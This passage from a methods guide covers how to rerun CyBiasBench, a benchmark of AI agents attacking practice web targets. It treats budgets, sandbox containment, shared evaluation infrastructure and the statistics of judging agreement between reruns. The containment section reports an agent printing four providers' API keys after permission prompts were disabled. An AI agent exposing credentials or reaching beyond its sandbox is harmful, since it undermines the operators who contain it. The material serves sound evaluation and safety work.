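The number of tokens needed to run the agents again probably varies widely with the agent and with whether it chooses the attack family freely or is given one in the prompt. Tokens used per successful attempt rose for every agent when the prompt named a family, by only 4% for GLM but by 277% for Codex (from about 326,000 to 1.23 million).

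The lower success rate explains only part of the rise in Codex's tokens per success. Its mean ASR fell from 0.213 to 0.141, which would raise tokens per success by about half if it used the same number of tokens per attempt. The actual rise was almost fourfold, so Codex seems to have used roughly two and a half times as many tokens per attempt. This estimate is approximate because the ASR is an average over sessions, while the token figure combines all of them. A replicator should therefore include some steered sessions in the trial before setting a budget.

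Running out of money partway through can also bias a comparison. Dhuri's prepaid credit for Gemini CLI ran out before the end, so that agent completed fewer tasks than planned. Alternating between agents would spread the missing tasks more evenly, but only if each provider's account has enough credit.

Lim and colleagues expect reviewers to run a single new session. This is a cheap and reasonable way to test whether the set-up works, but it can't test a claim about differences between agents.

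### Containment

Re-running CyBiasBench means launching agents with attack tools and telling them to use their own judgment. The main safety requirement is that their traffic can reach only the practice target and the model provider.

In *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) divide agents into four levels of authority. At the lowest level, an agent only reads and explains. At the second, it proposes changes without running anything. At the third, it edits files and runs tools inside a sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems. At the highest, its actions can affect shared code, credentials or working systems. They recommend stronger controls at each step up, including isolated networks and secrets, logs of every action, human approval and a plan for incidents.

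CyBiasBench belongs at the third level only while the sandbox contains its agents. A fault in the network settings could move them to the fourth level, so a replicator should prepare for that level from the start.

The prompt isn't enough to contain an agent, so a replicator should also restrict its network access. All the CyBiasBench prompts instruct the agent to stay within the target's scope, but only the guided prompts, which list the attack families, explicitly ban accessing or scanning other systems. This extra difference slightly weakens the comparison between guided and unguided prompts, but a replicator should keep the original wording so that the sessions remain comparable.

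Lim and colleagues ran everything in isolated Docker networks, but an agent that uses a commercial model still needs a connection to its provider. In Dhuri's set-up, for example, the container could reach only the model provider and a local practice service, and each step had a limit of 15 minutes. Dhuri had switched off the harnesses' own permission prompts, so these outer limits restricted the agents instead.

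That set-up also exposed the API keys of four providers to every agent, and one agent printed all four during a run. No agent used another provider's key. A safer design keeps the keys outside the container, in a small relay that adds the right key to each request on its way to the provider. CyBiasBench already sends GLM's requests through a similar relay.

Some providers also offer web search that runs on their own servers. A network filter around the container may not stop it, because the search request travels through the same connection as the model's answers. The replicator has to switch such tools off separately. If the original agents could use them, the replicator needs to report this difference between the two studies.

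Before the first session, the team should confirm from inside the agent's container that the container can't connect to an outside server the team owns. During the sessions, the set-up should log every connection the container attempts, including refused ones. CyBiasBench's proxy records only traffic to the target, so it could miss attempts to connect elsewhere. The team can publish the number of refused connections per session because it contains no attack content.

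### Shared infrastructure

Much of this work is the same for every cyber study, so teams could save effort by sharing it. The UK AI Security Institute released the open-source package *Inspect Cyber* for this purpose. Researchers define each test in two configuration files, one for the evaluation and one for the infrastructure it needs, and can create variants with different prompts or tools. The package also encourages them to check that each task is solvable. Before releasing it, the institute used it internally for several months on tasks ranging from capture-the-flag challenges to simulated company networks.

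For CyBiasBench, one file could contain the four prompt conditions and the scoring, and the other could contain the agent's container, the target and the recording proxy. A second team would have less set-up code to write and fewer chances to make a mistake. The solvability check would need adapting because these sessions have no single correct solution. It could instead use a list of requests known to work on each target.

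The package alone can't preserve the original comparison. Inspect Cyber supports custom agents, so a team could try running Claude Code or Codex CLI inside it. If the team instead used one common agent for all the models, it would learn more about the models but would no longer be testing the original agents.

For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues used shared infrastructure to run 21,730 sessions with nine models on nine benchmarks. The sessions cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. Their system spreads the work over hundreds of virtual machines, which reduces the time from weeks to hours. Adding a benchmark once took up to a week of one person's work and now takes hours. The common system also allows new comparisons between models. Previously, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for at least four of the listed models in the same harness.

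The price doesn't transfer directly to cyber tests, because the nine benchmarks cover programming, web browsing, science and customer service. Kapoor and colleagues left cybersecurity for later because it was difficult to integrate. The leaderboard's website does, however, have a ranking for Cybench. Cyber tasks often need vulnerable servers, several connected containers and strict network rules, which a system for ordinary tasks may not provide.

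When many people share a system, somebody is more likely to find its errors, but until then an error can affect all of their studies. Kapoor and colleagues found bugs in the logging software and in the program that connected the harnesses to different models, and helped fix them. After paying for the sessions, they also discovered that one customer-service agent had access to leaked benchmark data, and had to exclude its results.

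No shared system can keep a commercial model available. By August 2026, developers had retired three of the nine models in the leaderboard paper (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash). OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. Outsiders will then be unable to use the developers' ordinary services to repeat the sessions for at least six of the nine models. They can still re-score those sessions, because Kapoor and colleagues published all the logs.

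Shared infrastructure is therefore most useful soon after a study appears. If Lim and colleagues had released CyBiasBench in a form that could be started within a day, another team could have finished an independent run while all five models were still available. A journal or conference could arrange such a run during review, when the original team can still answer questions about the set-up.

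## Deciding whether a new run agrees with the old one

A recomputed table should match the original exactly, but new agent sessions should not be held to that standard. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same programming task at temperature 0. The model's first 93 tokens were the same in both runs, but it then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. Its first command searched a single file in one case and a whole directory in the other. The first run failed and the second succeeded.

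Setting the temperature to 0 only delays the first difference between runs. For another model, DeepSWE-preview, it moved the median position of that difference from the 5th token to the 56th. If agreement required identical output, nearly every rerun would therefore fail, even one by the original team on the same day.

### Four standards of agreement

A replicator can instead ask for one of the following:

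- the same direction, so that the agent that was ahead is still ahead
- the same ranking of all the agents
- an estimate within a stated margin of the original
- the same outcome on each task

A rerun can meet one of these standards and fail another. In the GPT-5 harness study, Dhakal and colleagues ran each harness twice on the 104 XBOW challenges under the same conditions, so the second pass can serve as a rerun of the first. The five-challenge margin used below is only an illustration.

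| Standard | Second pass compared with the first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Codex solves more than OpenCode and Pi | 70 against 54 and 46 | Pass |
| Same ranking of the three | OpenCode and Pi swap places | Fail |
| Score within five challenges | Changes of 0 (Codex), 3 (OpenCode) and 12 (Pi) | Pass for Codex and OpenCode, fail for Pi |
| Same outcome on every challenge | 22 (Codex), 23 (OpenCode) and 26 (Pi) outcomes changed | Fail for all three |

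The right standard depends on the claim. The claim that Codex is the best of the three only requires the new run to agree on direction. A leaderboard requires the same ranking, but this is a strict test when agents are nearly tied. OpenCode and Pi were only one challenge apart in the first pass, so their swap is weak evidence that the runs disagree. A claim that an agent can break a particular application requires outcomes to match task by task. The replicator should choose the standard before running anything, because almost any result will satisfy at least one of the four.

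### The same total from different challenges

Codex solved 70 challenges in each pass, but only 59 of them in both.

| | Solved in second pass | Not solved in second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in first pass | 59 | 11 |
| Not solved in first pass | 11 | 23 |

Between the two passes, 22 outcomes changed but the total stayed the same, so a reader who saw only the totals would have thought nothing had changed. Dhakal and colleagues also report how many challenges were solved in both passes, which reveals the changes. To find out which challenges changed, a reader needs their released table of individual attempts, which has 1,456 rows, enough for 14 passes of 104 challenges.

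The changed outcomes also show how much the total varies by chance. If an agent solves challenge $i$ with probability $p_i$ in each pass, the outcome changes between passes with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$. This is also how much the challenge adds to the variance of the difference between the two totals. The number of changed outcomes is therefore an estimate of that variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{difference})=\sum_i 2p_i(1-p_i)\approx 22 .$$

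The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 4.7 challenges. A second total of 66 or 74 would also have been unsurprising, so the exact match at 70 was partly luck.

Pi's fall from 58 to 46 was larger than this kind of noise usually produces. Pi lost 19 challenges and gained 7. The McNemar test, which can compare two passes of one agent as well as two agents, gives a p-value of about 0.03. That is weak evidence because we looked at three harnesses, but it would justify checking the second pass's logs for a provider fault or an update.

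The usual margin of error for a success rate is too wide for comparing a rerun with the original run, because it treats the challenges as a random sample. A rerun uses the same challenges, so differences in their difficulty add no noise. For Codex, the usual formula gives a standard deviation of 6.8 challenges for the difference between the two runs, instead of 4.7. Zhou (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, similarly found that on a code-writing benchmark, a margin calculated by pooling all the repeated attempts was about twice as wide as it should be for the same problems and about half as wide as it should be for new ones.

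### How many sessions a rerun needs

In CyBiasBench, Claude's mean session ASR is 0.324 and Codex's is 0.213, a gap of 0.111. OpenAI has probably retired the model behind Codex, but the calculation for a rerun is the same for any two agents.

It requires the standard deviation of the session rates, which Lim and colleagues don't print. The figures below assume 0.20 for both agents. A reader with the release can replace this assumption with the real value from the `session_asr` column. With $n$ sessions per agent, the 95% margin of error on the gap is

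$$1.96\times0.20\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} .$$

The margin of error on the gap is about 0.09 with 36 sessions per agent and 0.18 with 9, so the smaller rerun can't confirm a gap of 0.11. Even if it found the same gap, the plausible values would range from Codex ahead by 0.07 to Claude ahead by 0.30.

The next table assumes a true gap of 0.111 and treats sessions as independent, which is reasonable for a claim about these three targets.

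| Sessions per agent | 95% margin on the gap | Chance that Claude comes out ahead | Chance of a statistically significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 65% | 7% |
| 9 | 0.18 | 88% | 22% |
| 36 | 0.09 | 99% | 65% |
| 51 | 0.08 | over 99% | 80% |

An exact repeat of the original design would therefore miss a real gap of this size about one time in three. A rerun without a significant difference hasn't refuted the original. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap $\delta$ when the standard deviation is $s$, a rerun needs about

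$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2s^2}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{15.7\,s^2}{\delta^2}$$

sessions per agent. Here that is 51, which five repetitions of each target and prompt would cover with 60.

Even this many sessions may be too few. Claude and Codex have the highest and lowest mean ASR of the five agents, and the largest gap in a study is usually partly due to chance, so the true gap may be smaller. If it were 0.08, the rerun would need about 100 sessions per agent.

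A replicator might instead ask whether the new gap differs from the old one by more than chance. The margin then includes noise from both studies and is about 0.21 with nine new sessions per agent. The rerun would count as agreeing even if Codex came out 0.09 ahead of Claude. Smaller reruns pass this test more easily, so passing it with only a few sessions is weak evidence of agreement.

Fixing a margin for agreement in advance, such as 0.05, avoids the problem, but that margin may be too narrow for the precision of the original result. The original gap has a margin of error of 0.09, so no number of new sessions could establish that the two studies agree to within 0.05.

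The printed effect sizes allow a rough check on the assumed standard deviation of 0.20. If the agent accounts for the same share of variation in the success rates as in their ranks, the standard deviation is about 0.16, and nine sessions per agent would still leave a margin of error of 0.15. For entropy, the same method gives a standard deviation of about 0.6 and a margin of about 0.57 with nine sessions per agent. Claude and Codex differ by 0.955 in entropy, so a small rerun could test the difference in how widely they spread their attempts, but not the difference in how often they succeed.

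Lim and colleagues expect reviewers to run a single session, which tests only the set-up. Even with one session per agent, Codex would come out ahead about a third of the time if the published gap were exactly right.

### How much repeated runs vary

The standard deviation differs widely between benchmarks, so it has to come from the benchmark being used. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points for a full run of 500 programming tasks. With that value, the formula above gives 36 runs per agent to detect a gap of 1 point, 9 runs for 2 points, and 2 runs for 5 points.

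Scores on smaller benchmarks are noisier. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compares several training runs of one model and attributes most of the variation in their scores to evaluation rather than training. Scores varied by 1.5 points on a benchmark with 500 tasks, and by 2.7 to 5.3 points on benchmarks with 50 to 127 tasks.

Outside cyber security, too, the total score can stay stable while results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, reports five runs of one configuration of GLM-5.1. The overall quality score averaged 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94. But of the 32 test cases, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. The researchers chose a mid-range model to expose this variation, so a much stronger or weaker one would probably have fewer mixed results.

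In other settings, even the total is unstable. *Business Arena* (2026) scores agents by their final wealth after running a business in a simulated marketplace. With ten runs per model, 35% of the variation in scores was between runs of the same model. The reported reliability is 0.893 for an average of five runs and 0.944 for ten, which implies about 0.63 for a single run and 0.83 for three. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average but lost money in one run, while four other models never did. A replicator whose only Gemini run was that one would have ranked it below all four. These figures come from only one simulated market, and the ranking might change in another.

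Scoring can add noise when a language model does it. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, three complete reruns gave standard deviations of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. Scoring fixed recordings three times with the same judge model still gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79. Three runs are too few to tell whether the agent or the judge adds more noise, but re-scoring fixed recordings measures the judge's part without running the agents again. CyBiasBench avoids this noise because its scoring scripts are deterministic.

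According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), reinforcement learning researchers had already found comparisons based on a few runs per task so unreliable that interval estimates became the recommended practice. Repeating runs also has limits, as in Miller's example. Zhou calculates that on the code-writing benchmark, even unlimited repeats would narrow the margin of error for new problems by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model.

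### Unequal repetition

Agents' scores are comparable only if each agent had the same number of attempts at each challenge. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on 30 of the XBOW challenges. They ran each of their own three agents, built around GPT-5, three times per challenge. They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.5 only once per challenge because its usage limit allowed about three runs a day. All four agents have a published score of 19 out of 30, but the score counts a challenge as solved if any run solved it, which gave the team's own agents two more chances at each challenge than Claude Code.

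The paper also reports how often each agent succeeded, which allows a fairer comparison.

| Agent | Solved in 1, 2 and 3 of three runs | Solved at least once | Average solved per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | 5, 2, 12 | 19 | 15.0 |
| Executor and evaluator | 2, 3, 14 | 19 | 16.7 |
| Planner, executor and evaluator | 1, 2, 16 | 19 | 17.7 |
| Claude Code | one run only | 19 | 19 |

The paper concludes that the agents perform comparably, but Claude Code scored higher than all three of the team's own agents on a single attempt. Its lead over the planner-based agent is small enough to be due to chance, and it is unknown how much Claude Code's score would vary across attempts. The team's agents clearly differ more in how reliably they solve tasks than in which tasks they can solve.

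If an agent solves a task in $c$ of $m$ runs, the chance that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen runs solved it is

$$1-\binom{m-c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}.$$

Summing this over the tasks gives the number of tasks an agent is expected to solve with $k$ chances. The executor, the simplest agent, is expected to solve 15 with one chance, 17.3 with two and 19 with three. When agents have unequal numbers of runs, a replicator can use the formula to compare them at the smallest number any agent had, but it can't replace Claude Code's missing runs.

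Best scores hide unreliability even when the number of runs is equal. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), where agents work with business software, Opus and Qwen had the same best score of 0.80 on one task, but Qwen didn't reach it in its other runs. On another task, the same model scored no points in one run and 68% of the points in another, although the software started in an identical state each time.

### When every run scores full marks

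A rerun can match the original perfectly because the task is too easy. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) tested three models on a written security audit of medical prediction software, with three runs per model on each of six versions of the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each scored full marks in all 18 runs, while GPT-4o did so in 11.

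The same result from a second team would confirm that GPT-4o is weaker on this task, but not that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are equally good. Eighteen successes in 18 independent runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 15%. One model could also be much more capable in ways the task doesn't test. The two did differ in cost, at $8 for GPT-4.1 and $12 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Scores near the ceiling also look more repeatable. In the harness study, Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 96 challenges in both passes, and only 6 outcomes changed, compared with 22 with GPT-5. Part of this stability is real reliability, but an agent that solves nearly everything has few outcomes left to change. A better agent could gain at most eight challenges, so the benchmark can barely measure further progress. Tasks that no agent solves cause the same problem at the bottom of the scale. Before a rerun,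 a replicator should count the tasks on which the original agents had different results, because only these can show a difference between the agents.

### Equivalent variants of a task

A rerun on the same tasks can't show whether an agent recognises a public challenge or works out the solution. Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (*Capture the Flags*, 2026) test this with a tool that rewrites a challenge's Python code without changing what the code does, so the original solution method still works. They used 16 challenges, each in 24 versions including the original, and ran 13 model configurations five times on every version.

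| Change to the code | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| New names for variables, functions and classes | 97.3% |
| Useless loops, conditions, functions and comments added together | 64.0% |
| New names and all of these additions | 55.7% |
| Automatic obfuscation, alone or with other changes | 23% to 29% |

The 98.0% reflects the researchers' decision to keep only challenges that strong models could already solve. The small effect of renaming is good evidence that the agents didn't depend on familiar names, but it doesn't rule out that they remembered the general method.

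The larger drops don't mean that the original result failed to replicate. The rewritten code keeps the flaw but takes more work to read, and the agents made almost twice as many tool calls when the researchers added all the useless code at once. In 97.9% of all failures, the agent ran out of its 200,000 tokens, so a larger budget might have recovered some of the loss. Variants that change only the surface, such as names, are the best for checking whether a result holds up because they shouldn't make the task harder.

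The variants also showed that some challenges no longer distinguish between agents. In three of these challenges, the agent only has to run a script that comes with the task, and nearly every model solved every version.

A similar test for CyBiasBench could rename the pages and parameters of Vuln-Shop while keeping its flaws. If the agents still chose the same kinds of attack, their habits would be less likely to come from familiarity with particular names. The scoring scripts contain rules for particular pages, so the team would have to update those rules too and use known requests to confirm that both versions are scored the same.

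### Finding the cause of a disagreement

When a rerun differs from the original by more than the agreed standard allows, the pattern of the changes often indicates the cause. The CyBiasBench release includes the following evidence.

| Possible cause | Typical pattern | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Changes in both directions, mostly where the original repetitions already differed | Session records |
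| Changed model | One agent changes on every target | Model names in the run script and in the new responses |
| Changed harness | One agent changes, perhaps with a jump in tokens or requests per session | Pinned versions in the build files, token summaries, trace |
| Changed target | All agents change on one target | Deployment scripts, paths and status codes in the trace |
| Scoring difference | All agents change on the same attack family | Scoring scripts, matched rules and success evidence in the trace |
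| Error in the original | The published figure doesn't follow from the released labels | Session records and trace |

The easiest checks should come first, starting with recomputing the original figure from the released labels. The replicator can then run the original scoring scripts on the new traffic. If the team has also used a newer version of the scripts, scoring the same traffic with both versions isolates the effect of scoring, because the agents' behaviour is the same in both results.

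The next step is to check whether chance could explain the difference. Repeated outcomes on the same task are more informative for this than totals. If an agent solved a task in all five original runs and in none of five new ones, chance is a poor explanation, because the probability of that sequence is at most about 1 in 1,000 under any constant success rate. If the agent solved a task in three of five runs and then in two of five, the difference needs no explanation beyond chance.

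A change in success rate may also reflect a change in what the agent attempts. An agent's pooled success rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\sum_i w_i a_i ,$$

where $w_i$ is the share of attempts in attack family $i$ and $a_i$ is the success rate within it. Suppose an agent splits its attempts evenly between an attack family where it succeeds half the time and one where it succeeds 10% of the time. Its overall rate is 30%. If only 20% of its attempts in the rerun go to the first attack family, the rate falls to 18%, although the agent is as good at each attack as before. The trace contains both parts of this calculation. A change in the shares suggests a different model, harness or prompt, while a change in success within one attack family for every agent suggests the target or the success verifier.

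The files alone can't always distinguish a changed model from a changed harness, since either may affect one agent in all its sessions. Telling them apart requires new sessions that change only one of the two, run while the old version is still available. When doubtful success verdicts depend on the withheld raw capture, the replicator can send the original team a list of the session identifiers and request numbers to check.

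If every check suggests that the two runs differ by chance, the best estimate combines them. Suppose a rerun with 36 sessions per agent found a gap of 0.03 between Claude and Codex, compared with the original 0.111. With the assumed standard deviation of 0.20, the difference between the two gaps is within its margin of error of 0.13. Pooling the runs gives 72 sessions per agent and a gap of about 0.07, with a margin of error of 0.065.
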